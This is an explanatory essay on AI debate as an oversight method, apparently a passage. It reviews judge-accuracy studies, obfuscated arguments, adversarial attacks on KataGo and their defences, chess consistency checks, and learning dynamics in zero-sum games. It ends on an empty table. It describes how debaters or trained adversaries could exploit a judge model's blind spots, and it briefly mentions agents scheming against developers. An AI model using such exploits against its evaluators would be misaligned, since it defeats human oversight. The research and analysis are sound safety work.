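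These results support debate over a single adviser, but they also show how weak the training signal might be. Suppose a judge is right 57.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and all the errors are random. Differences in win rate between strategies would then be about 15% as large as under a perfect judge, and training would need roughly 43 times as many debates. The weighted vote would reduce this to about 11 times, but each debate would require several verdicts.

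Another option is to use only the verdicts that judges are confident about. In a pooled sample, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of those where the judge's confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Only about 28% of the verdicts met this threshold. Training with this filter would also reward debaters for making judges feel certain.

The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. When a prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false broader belief, debate reduced its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. Their models probably had many of the facts already, or were following instructions to believe something else.

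Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about AI judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. In debates about COVID-19, models that imitated particular people's backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges. In Carro and colleagues' study, the strongest models without planted beliefs were also far more accurate than people, although most of them gained little from the debates.

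Whether voting helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Three judges who are each right 60% of the time, and err independently, reach a correct majority 64.8% of the time. Seven do so 71% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is right 60% of the time however many judges there are.

Carro and colleagues found signs of this in panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve its verdicts. When groups of three discussed the debate without having to agree, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 25.8% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. Discussion did help panels of seven that mixed models and personas, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The study didn't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

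All these debaters defended assigned statements, and Carro and colleagues did not train them to exploit the judges. Their results therefore concern typical arguments from a capable model and provide little evidence about the worst exploits that trained debaters might find.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Even an unbiased judge may be unable to reject a false argument if nobody can locate the error. Beth Barnes found this problem in experiments at OpenAI, which Irving described to 80,000 Hours. People debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Each time Barnes found a way for the liar to win, she changed the rules to prevent it, until she found one she couldn't fix. The liar would present a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake, and neither debater knew where it was. The honest debater could object that the argument was confused,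 but the liar would then ask why, if there was a flaw, the opponent couldn't point to it.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is flawed, and all of them look equally plausible. Bob knows that the conclusion is false but has time to challenge only one step, so he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the flawed one. If the judge accepts arguments in which Bob can't show a flaw, the false answer almost always wins. If the judge instead rejects long arguments that nobody can check completely, true answers that need such arguments lose too.

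Bob avoided this problem in the debate about prime numbers because he had enough computing power to know which number was false. In practice, Irving says, a very capable model might be good at finding evidence for a claim but bad at finding the evidence against it, and the claim would then win by default. He thinks other methods that use AI systems to help supervise AI systems could fail in the same way.

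A game of Go played to the end gets a correct score even if neither player notices a mistake. The players may badly misjudge positions along the way, but nobody wins because the opponent failed to explain why a position was bad. The nearest equivalent is resignation, which AlphaGo Zero's developers could check by playing some of the games to the end, but a debate about a 1,000-step argument may be too long to finish.

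Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters should be able to win by admitting ignorance, as long as they can justify it. Their example is a debate, limited to 100 moves, about who is winning a long game. Alice says that 100 moves are too few to settle the question. The two then play on, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her; otherwise, she has shown that the answer depends on later moves.

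It is harder to prove that nobody can check an argument made in ordinary language. If judges accept such claims too readily, the best strategy may be to argue that nobody can know anything. Researchers have since designed other protocols to deal with obfuscated arguments, including prover–estimator debate, but Irving told 80,000 Hours, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

### Questions that no later fact can settle

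The experiments with detective stories, digits and scientific claims all had correct answers, so researchers could check the verdicts against them. A choice between two immigration policies may have no correct answer. Two judges can understand every argument and still disagree because they care about different things. No later event will show which of them was right, so nobody can measure the judges' error rate or tell whether their errors are random.

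Irving and colleagues recognise that someone could expect debate to work for telling cats from dogs but not for complex moral questions. To test whether arguments can move people away from mistaken moral sentiments, they suggest choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased and measuring whether debates of two or three steps reduce the bias. The test would be informative where researchers agree on what counts as bias.

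Questions of this kind also often depend on weighing many considerations, while a debate follows a single line of argument. One debater can summarise the balance of evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the considerations combine simply, such as by addition, but Irving and colleagues are unsure whether it works in general.

The difficulty extends to some questions about facts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers how people might use AI research to decide whether a new AI agent is scheming, meaning it secretly works against its developers. One smaller question might be how relevant an experiment on another model is. Existing methods, including debate, assume that one person can answer each such question clearly and correctly. The paper argues that breaking a problem down can still help if the parts are easier to judge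 than the whole, but leaves open how often this is true of such research. If several answers share the same uncertainty, treating them as independent evidence will also make the overall conclusion too confident.

A defender of debate could reply that, on questions of value, an AI system should learn what people conclude after hearing the best arguments. The judge's verdict would then define success, somewhat as the score does in Go. But a manipulated verdict would also count as success unless there were some independent way to tell good arguments from manipulation. Irving and colleagues suggest it may be enough to know which questions people can't judge reliably. Developers can find this out by testing judges when the answers are known, but they have no answer key for questions of value.

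## The case that self-play leaves blind spots even under perfect rules

A finished game of Go has a definite winner, so nobody can win by exploiting a judge's mistakes. Even so, self-play can leave a program with serious weaknesses, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the leading open-source Go program. Their program won almost every game against KataGo, even though it can be beaten by most amateurs.

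Wang and colleagues knew that KataGo must have some weaknesses, because optimal play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. But these could have been very hard to find, since self-play tends to expose the easy exploits and train them away. They also had reason to expect Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo was far stronger than any human and was trained entirely to beat an opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues had also argued in 2020 that cycles like rock-paper-scissors become rarer in real games as the players improve. Wang and colleagues concluded from their results that being very strong on average doesn't make a system reliable in the worst case.

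### How to train an adversary

Wang and colleagues call their method victim-play. The adversary learns from its games against the victim, a frozen copy of KataGo that doesn't learn.

1. The adversary starts with a network that plays at random.
2. It plays against the victim and chooses its moves by tree search, much as AlphaZero does. Within the search, the adversary's network proposes its own moves, while KataGo's network supplies the replies.
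3. Training uses only the adversary's turns, so that the adversary learns to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
4. Once the adversary wins often enough, it moves on to a harder victim. The first victims are early versions of KataGo without search, and the last is the strongest version with more and more search.

A self-play program can use its own network to predict its opponent's moves, because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary can't do this, so Wang and colleagues let it run KataGo's network on any position without seeing the network's parameters. Apart from this access, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

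The predictions left out KataGo's own search. Including it would have made them more accurate but multiplied the computation by the number of positions KataGo examines before each move (its "visits"). The predictions were good enough without it.

A win over KataGo would not by itself reveal a blind spot, because a stronger player would also beat it. Wang and colleagues therefore wanted an adversary that needed much less training than KataGo and lost to players KataGo could beat.

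### A dispute about passing

The first adversary had 0.13% as much training as KataGo, yet won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, when KataGo was far ahead but some of the adversary's hopeless stones were still on the board. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, those stones counted as alive, so KataGo got no points for the territory around them.

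Human players normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them before scoring, so a person might also have passed. Some people therefore suggested that KataGo was only following human custom. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under variants of these rules, and that they had set it to play by them and switched off its optional features for human-style play.

However, the weakness was easy to fix. Wang and colleagues changed KataGo so that it could pass only when passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

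### The cyclic attack

When Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the modified KataGo, the new adversary exposed a much deeper problem. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a large ring, and then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as any competent amateur would, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the ring and takes a decisive lead.

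KataGo's network typically estimates its winning chance at more than 99% for most of such a game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search, with the passing fix | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096, with the passing fix | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

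With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Only 50 games were played at ten million visits, so the adversary's true win rate there could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%, but even 58% is remarkable for such a weak player. The adversary used only 600 visits, and giving it more didn't help.

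Its training took the equivalent of one V100 AI chip running for 2,223 days. Wang and colleagues put this at about 14% of KataGo's training compute.

The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it had never played either program before and still used KataGo's network to predict their moves. People were much better at transferring the attack to other programs. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and he also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits. Other players have since beaten several more programs in the same way.

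KataGo's developer, David Wu, recalled in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (posting as lightvector) that people first noticed the weakness around 2020 or 2021, and that the other programs he tested shared it. Wang and colleagues attacked a network from June 2022, so another year or more of self-play had not removed the weakness.

### Training on attack positions

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 50 games against the latest network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against that network, the adversary won 47% of games in which KataGo used 4,096 visits.

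Tseng, McLean and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, continued this work in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They attacked KataGo's networks from December 2023 and May 2024 and tried two defences of their own.

Tseng and colleagues trained two new adversaries against KataGo's December 2023 network. One used a cyclic attack, and the other used what they call the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, which brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life.

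KataGo's developers added positions from the cyclic and gift attacks to its training in February 2024. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary's from 91% to zero at 512. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which used a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of its games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They stopped training it because of cost, while its win rate was still rising.

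### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the victim and training the adversary. They started from the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved victim.

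Each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. Later victims could still beat earlier adversaries, so this was not a rock-paper-scissors cycle. But the victims rarely reached a 100% win rate, although the adversaries were weak players, and new adversaries kept beating them with slightly different rings. The last adversary won 42% of its games against the last victim even at 65,536 visits.

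This last test could have been unfair, because the adversary had trained against every earlier version of the victim. So Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries that had never played against the intermediate versions. One started from an early checkpoint of the original adversary, before it had learned the cyclic attack, and still ended up using a ring. Both usually won at 512 visits but almost never at 4,096.

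Training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the victims. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the best hope for this defence is a faster way to find new attacks. The defence also made KataGo somewhat worse at ordinary Go. The last victim lost 66% of its games to the original KataGo network when both used 4,096 visits.

### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs probably all used convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points on the board, layer by layer. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that might fail for large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch through self-play. They estimated that it played about as well as the best humans with 32,768 visits,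 and with more visits it won two of three games against professionals.

A new cyclic adversary beat the transformer in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, also won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then built a position on a small 11×11 board in which Black was winning by a cyclic attack. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring of stones, its estimate for White dropped to 1.7%, which was about right. At 2,048 visits, it also evaluated the original position correctly.

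The table summarises the attacks on the defended programs. Its last column compares the computation used to train the adversary, including the earlier adversaries it started from, with that used to train the victim.

| Defence | Adversary | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
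| Attack positions, May 2024 | Larger cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Last in the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Separate, from early checkpoint | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Separate, from original adversary | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

In their introduction, Tseng and colleagues report higher win rates, 92% against KataGo's own defence and 90% against the nine-round defence, but don't say how much the victims searched. The 90% is for the same adversary that won 59% and 42% in the table. It had trained against victims with at most 512 visits, with a target win rate of 90%. Since win rates fall as the victim searches more, the higher figures probably come from tests with fewer visits.

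The compute shares also depend on how much compute went into training the system under attack. Tseng and colleagues put the original adversary's share at 10%, not the 14% that Wang and colleagues reported, because they estimated that KataGo's training had used more compute. The transformer's share is as high as 467% because the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training. Adapting the original adversary to beat it took 409 GPU-days.

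Most of the shares overstate the compute needed by an attacker who already has an earlier adversary. Tseng and colleagues needed only 293 more GPU-days to produce the adversary that beat the May 2024 network, less than 1% of the compute used to train that network.

### How much the defences helped

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. *Beyond the Board*, a blog post about the same experiments, notes that new attacks took more computation to find than attacks on the undefended program had. The original adversary won 97% of its games at 4,096 visits, and none of the new ones did as well against a defended KataGo at that level.

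But none of the programs had what Tseng and colleagues call human robustness, which means not making game-losing mistakes that an ordinary human player would avoid. A program can lose and still meet this standard if a person taking over at the critical moment could not reliably have saved the game. In every cyclic attack they found, an amateur could have saved it. Pelrine could also still win by hand. He copied the larger ring and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt, although an earlier version of the attack had taken him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits.

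In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that the attack on the transformer and a seemingly new one on the nine-round victim were still cyclic attacks. This suggests that the programs generalise poorly, since people who learn to stop one cyclic attack can usually stop them all. It also means that most of the successful attacks exploit the same flaw, so they are weaker evidence that Go programs have many unrelated flaws. The gift attack is the main exception, and it rarely works when KataGo searches deeply.

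It is unclear how vulnerable KataGo is today, because the newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's release notes up to May 2026, the latest being *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), do not mention a fix for cyclic groups. This is weak evidence that the vulnerability remains, because newly trained networks could have reduced it without changes to the software.

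An October 2025 release of KataGo added an experimental feature for blind spots. If someone analysing a game leads KataGo to a strong move it had missed, the program can retain that move when it returns to an earlier position. The feature is off by default, and someone still has to find the move first. The May 2026 release added experimental support for training transformers, but Tseng and colleagues' results give little reason to expect a transformer to solve the problem by itself. Their transformer was fairly small, though, and they don't rule out that a much deeper one would do better.

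### Whether self-play is to blame

Tseng and colleagues call self-play a "likely remaining candidate" for the cause of the weakness. Different Go programs share the weakness, so the cause is probably something they have in common. The transformer experiment suggests that the cause isn't their convolutional networks, which leaves their training. A program may explore little when its opponent is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way. If neither copy detects that a ring is in danger, neither will attack it, and the games will seldom correct the mistake.

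A better-understood weakness fits this explanation. The transformer lost one of its games against professionals after misplaying the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening. Early versions of KataGo had the same problem, which its developers eventually fixed by adding positions from the opening to its training. KataGo now starts about 14% of its self-play games from special positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches. Tseng and colleagues did not have these positions when they trained the transformer, so self-play apparently left the same gap in two kinds of network.

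The same remedy has not worked for rings. In the nine-round experiment, each victim played nearly a fifth of its games against an opponent that played nothing like it, and it still lost to new kinds of ring. So a lack of variety in self-play can't be the whole explanation. The networks also fail to learn a general idea from the examples they get. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the cause could be AlphaZero-style training or deep learning more generally. Image classifiers, which don't learn through self-play, are also easy to fool.

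A direct test would be to train similar networks with and without self-play and attack both. Wang and colleagues suggest looking at methods such as DeepNash's, or training against a population of different opponents. But neither group tested these methods in Go.

### Contradictory evaluations in chess

None of these studies attacked a chess program in the same way, but *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) found mistakes in Leela Chess Zero without having to beat it. Although people can't tell whether a superhuman program has judged a position correctly, they can tell that at least one of its judgments is wrong when it gives different values to two positions that must have the same value.

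Fluri and colleagues used four such checks:

- Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling should not change its value.
- Swapping the two players' positions should not change the value for the player to move.
- If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the expected result.
- Playing the move that the program itself recommends should not change the expected result much.

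Leela uses the same scale as AlphaGo Zero, from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). If draws are ignored, a difference of 0.5 means a difference of 25 percentage points in the chance of winning. The table gives the share of positions where the two values differed by more than 0.1 and by more than 0.5 when Leela used 400 visits.

| Check | Positions tested | Over 0.1 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
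| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapped players | 400,000 | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because White could then force checkmate.

More search reduced the failures only slowly. With eight times as many visits, the number of failures fell to between a third and a seventh of what it had been. Fluri and colleagues also looked for failures deliberately, using an algorithm that kept altering positions to make the contradictions larger. At 1,600 visits, it found the worst failures, differences above 0.75, about nine times as often as random sampling did.

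These results are only loosely comparable to the attacks on KataGo. The rotation test used randomly generated positions without pawns, which seldom occur in real games, and an opponent may not be able to steer Leela into a position that it misjudges. Fluri and colleagues also found contradictions in Stockfish, including when it used its old handwritten scoring formula, so mistakes of this kind can arise without self-play. The chess results do support the more general point that a program can be superhuman overall and still make individual mistakes that a beginner would recognise.

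### From Go to debate

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (Gleave and McLean, 2023) applies the KataGo results to AI safety. Many proposals for training a powerful AI system rely on a second system to evaluate it. In debate, the second system would be the judge model. The debaters would have the same incentive to exploit its mistakes as the adversary had to exploit KataGo's. If the judge model is as fragile as KataGo, even unsophisticated debaters could do so.

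Gleave and McLean rate the risk of exploitation as high for debate and similar methods, and low to medium for imitation learning. Their ratings, which they call subjective, depend on both the incentive and the ability to exploit the evaluator. A system trained by imitation only copies demonstrations, so it gains nothing by fooling anyone. However, imitation would limit the system to roughly human ability, a limit debate is meant to overcome.

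The Go results also raise a concern about the debaters, even if the judge makes no mistakes. In the case for debate, Bob's silence counts as evidence that there is no good objection. But Alice and Bob are copies of the same network, so they may share a blind spot. Alice could make a false claim in good faith and Bob could accept it, much as both copies of KataGo could overlook the danger to a ring. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that the claim is true.

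KataGo's blind spot rarely affects ordinary games, and the same might be true of a debater's blind spot in debates on ordinary questions. Gleave and McLean accept that some exploitable mistakes would be harmless. They worry mainly about cases where training itself rewards a powerful system for finding the mistakes.

### Would more search help?

Every attack became less successful as the victim searched more, so debaters might avoid similar mistakes by thinking longer. The two separate adversaries in the nine-round experiment won most games against a victim using 512 visits, but 5% or less against one using 4,096. Search also stopped the attack that made KataGo pass too early, and according to Gleave and McLean, 32 visits were enough to do so.

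Search helped much less against the strongest cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues compared its benefit with that of the same extra search against an ordinary opponent, the victim itself at a fixed number of visits. The victims needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat themselves. Wang and colleagues conclude that search is useful but will not make a program fully robust.

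Search may help debaters less than it helps Go programs. A Go program can search through to the end of a game, where the rules determine the score, but a debater that simulates the rest of a debate has to predict the verdict. If it uses the judge model to do this, more search will also make it better at finding the model's mistakes.

### Does an attack need a frozen victim?

The adversary had advantages that a debater might lack. It trained for thousands of GPU-days against opponents that did not adapt, and it could query KataGo's network without limit. A debater's opponent changes throughout training, so a trick that works at one stage may stop working later.

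The judge may stay the same, though. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, one fixed model judged all the training debates, and that judge resembles the frozen KataGo more closely than either debater does. Once somebody has found an attack, others can also learn it without so much access. Pelrine needed only the records of the adversary's games to learn the ring attack, and Gleave and McLean report that he adapted it to Leela Zero after a few games of trial and error. Debaters that start as language models can already persuade people in many ways, so they would not have to learn them all from random play.

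Gleave and McLean suggest that developers periodically return the debaters to an earlier checkpoint and retrain them with the latest judge model. It would then be acceptable for a new trick to fool the judge once, as long as the same trick did not work again. If the retrained debaters behaved differently from the original ones, that would be a sign that the original ones had been exploiting the old judge.

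### Do learning opponents close the gaps?

If Alice discovers an argument that Bob can't answer, he will keep losing to it until he learns a reply. The Go results are encouraging here, because the victims learned to beat known adversaries quickly and with little compute. In the nine-round experiment, defence took far less compute than attack.

But KataGo had always trained against a learning opponent, and the weakness lasted for years. Such an opponent helps only after one of the players has found the exploit. Debaters trained through self-play would fix the weaknesses they found but might keep the others.

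The judge model can learn too, if people keep correcting it. A reader of Gleave and McLean's essay argued that this makes the problem less serious than it looks. When debaters exploit the model, their bad arguments appear in the debates that people check, and the people's verdicts teach the model to reject such arguments. The model only needs to judge the current debaters' arguments accurately, rather than withstand every possible attack. In this view, a fragile judge model mainly means that training needs more human verdicts, and larger models have tended to need fewer.

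Gleave partly agreed, but thought the number of verdicts might be enormous if people had to correct almost every exploit separately. Models had remained vulnerable even after deliberate training against attacks, so he also doubted that occasional corrections would succeed. He was most concerned about long training that takes a system well beyond human ability, because collecting enough human verdicts would then be too expensive and developers would have to rely more on the model. Both sides accepted that the method fails if the debaters can fool the people who make the corrections.

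## Does self-play settle near optimal play, and how could anyone tell?

Debate depends on training that brings both debaters close to optimal play. Mathematicians have found that when two learners keep adjusting to each other in small zero-sum games, the simplest learning methods often fail to settle.

### Why two learners can circle an equilibrium

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a point if the coins match, and the second wins a point if they differ. At the only equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time.

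Let x be the first player's chance of showing heads minus their chance of showing tails, and let y be the same for the second player. The first player's average payoff is then xy and the second player's is −xy. Suppose both learn by gradient steps, so each repeatedly changes its strategy a little in the direction that would have raised its own payoff. With a step size of η,

new x = x + ηy

new y = y − ηx

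If the second player shows too many heads, the first learns to show more heads too. The second player then learns to show tails, the first follows, and so on. Squaring both lines and adding them gives

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²) × (x² + y²)

The equilibrium is at x = y = 0, so x² + y² is the squared distance from it. This distance grows with every update, however small the step. If the players instead take turns, so that the second responds to the first's new strategy, x² + y² + ηxy stays constant, so they circle the equilibrium without converging to it or drifting away.

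The table shows each player's chance of showing heads when η is 0.5 and the first player starts at 70%.

| Updates | Both update at once: first, second | Players take turns: first, second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70%, 50% | 70%, 50% |
| 2 | 65%, 30% | 65%, 33% |
| 4 | 41%, 20% | 46%, 31% |
| 6 | 13%, 36% | 31%, 48% |
| 8 | 9%, 76% | 34%, 66% |

The same problem arises in games other than matching pennies. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, studied a popular learning rule that multiplies the probability of each choice by a factor based on its payoff. They proved that learners using it move away from equilibrium in zero-sum games that have an equilibrium in which every choice has some probability. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) notes that this divergence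 result extends to a broad family of learning rules, including gradient steps, and holds even if the steps shrink over time. It also proves that players who take turns updating keep circling. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) extends the divergence result to players who learn from sampled moves, as debaters would.

With infinitely small steps, learners no longer drift outward, but they still circle. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that such learners keep returning almost exactly to where they started. They also found that the learners gradually stop using choices that no equilibrium uses, so the remaining cycling is among choices that equilibrium play uses.

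### How honest debaters could forget

A game with three strategies shows when play could cycle from honesty back to lying, as Irving and colleagues feared. A vigilant debater is honest and can expose lies, a trusting debater is honest but can't, and a liar beats the trusting debater but loses to the vigilant one. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1.

If vigilant and trusting debaters tie, vigilance is never worse than trust, and the learners described above will stop lying. But once lying stops, training no longer rewards vigilance. Any mixture with at most half trusting debaters is an equilibrium, because a liar would lose at least as often as it won. Neural networks often lose skills that training no longer exercises, so the trusting share could drift upwards. If it passed one half, liars would win more often than they lost, and training would reward lying again.

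Now suppose vigilance has a small drawback, perhaps because it takes up capacity that the network could use to argue better, so that a trusting debater beats a vigilant one by 0.1 per debate on average. The game is then a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors. Its only equilibrium is about 47.6% vigilant, 47.6% trusting and 4.8% lying, and simple learners will circle it. Some lying is therefore part of optimal play, as in the comparison with poker.

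The numbers are invented, but any positive penalty for vigilance would have the same effect. The size of this effect in real debaters is uncertain, because a language model learns a lot about lies before debate training begins and may not forget it quickly. AlphaGo Zero also improved without visible cycling, though Go is an easier case because optimal play doesn't require randomness.

### What the remedies guarantee

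One remedy is to average each player's strategies over all of training. The average approaches equilibrium if both players have low regret, as in the poker theorem. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proves that gradient learners can have low regret even while their latest strategies move away from equilibrium, at least when each player has two choices. If the players take turns, the error of the average can shrink in proportion to 1/T after T rounds, according to *O(1/T) Time-Average Convergence in a Generalization of Multiagent Zero-Sum Games* (2021). Halving the error bound then takes twice as much training, compared with four times as much for counterfactual regret minimisation.

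For debaters, averaging could mean saving many versions during training and choosing one at random before each debate. In the example where vigilance carries a penalty, the resulting debater would still lie about 5% of the time, because averaging preserves any lying that is part of the equilibrium. Nobody has proved that large neural networks achieve low regret. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) also shows that averaging can fail when the payoffs change during learning. This is a concern for debate because developers would probably keep retraining the judge model.

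Another remedy is to train against a pool of past opponents, as the first AlphaGo did. In the earlier example, training against a pool favours vigilance over trust whenever liars make up more than about 4.8% of it. Irving and colleagues say that pools sometimes prevent cycles but aren't guaranteed to. The closest theoretical result is Julia Robinson's 1951 proof about fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies. She showed that the players' averages approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. But her proof assumes an exact best response every time, and a pool of debaters contains only the kinds of lies that training has already produced.

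DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the war game StarCraft II, in a league of programs. The main players trained against themselves and past versions, with more games against those that were hard to beat. Other programs, called exploiters, trained to beat the current main players or to find weaknesses in the whole league. AlphaStar reached the game's top human rank in 2019, which is good evidence that a league can produce strong players, but no theorem guarantees that the exploiters will find every weakness. Go programs went through similar rounds of attack and defence, and new adversaries kept beating them.

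It is also possible to change the update rule so that the latest strategy converges. In an optimistic update, each player extrapolates from the opponent's last change:

new x = x + η × (2y − previous y)

new y = y − η × (2x − previous x)

Both players are within about six percentage points of 50% after eight updates, using the same start and step size as in the table. Daskalakis and Panageas proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018) that a similar change makes the latest strategies converge when players learn by multiplying probabilities.

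A constant pull towards a reference strategy also works, as in magnetic mirror descent. In matching pennies, a pull of strength α towards equal chances changes the first player's update to x + η(y − αx). If the second player's update has the same pull, each round multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by (1 − ηα)² + η². When η and α are both 0.5, this factor is about 0.81, so the players approach equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues' learners also have a penalty, but its influence fades because they weigh it against their accumulated payoffs.

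If the reference strategy isn't optimal, a constant pull towards it makes the players settle at a point shifted away from optimal play and towards the reference. For debaters, the reference would normally be the language model from before debate training, so they might keep some of its mistakes. The proofs for all these methods also cover only players who adjust probabilities directly, whereas training a language model adjusts billions of parameters that affect many probabilities at once.

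### Measuring the distance from optimal play

In a symmetric game, a program wins half its games against itself no matter how well it plays. Its win rate in self-play therefore does not measure its skill, and researchers need another test.

The best test is to compute an exact best response to the program's strategy. This was possible for Cepheus because limit poker is small enough, although its strategy still takes up 11 terabytes. A perfect opponent would win only about a thousandth of a big blind per hand against it. No-limit poker is far too large for this calculation, so for a long time researchers compared programs only by playing them against each other.

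*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a test called local best response, which takes less computation. Running it requires knowing how often the program would take each action with each possible hand.

1. At the start, the tester treats every hand the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the program's actions, the tester updates these probabilities. If the program usually raises with strong hands, for example, a raise makes strong hands more likely.
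3. For each possible bet, the tester calculates how often the program would fold, and how often the tester's own cards would win if nobody bet again.
4. The tester chooses the action with the highest expected profit.

The tester looks only one action ahead, but it plays by the rules, so it can't win more on average than the true best response would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability. The table gives the largest average win against each program, in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

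| Program | Loss to local best response |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |
| Folding every hand | 750 |

Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the main annual competition for poker programs, where fewer than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand separated the top three in their matches. Yet against an opponent suited to exploiting it, either program would have lost less by folding every hand. Slumbot had beaten Act1 but was more exploitable. Most of the losses arose because the programs treated similar hands as identical.

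Local best response can also miss large weaknesses. Lisý and Bowling tested it against a program that distinguished every hand but considered only a few bet sizes. When local best response used the same few sizes, it lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, although an exact best response limited to those sizes would have won 90. With more bet sizes, it won 2,403. Moravčík and colleagues later found that local best response could not beat DeepStack, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that DeepStack was close to optimal.

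Chess programs can be tested exactly in positions with at most seven pieces. Computers have worked backwards from the end of the game to find the result of every such position with best play, and endgame tablebases list these results. If a program's move turns a win into a draw, the tablebase proves that the move was a mistake. A program could pass this test and still play badly in the opening.

Trained adversaries, like those that beat KataGo, can test a program even in a large game. So can cross-play, which matches versions of the program saved at different points in training. If an older version beats a newer one, training may be cycling through strategies instead of improving the program.

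| Method | What it can establish | Use for debate |
|---|---|---|
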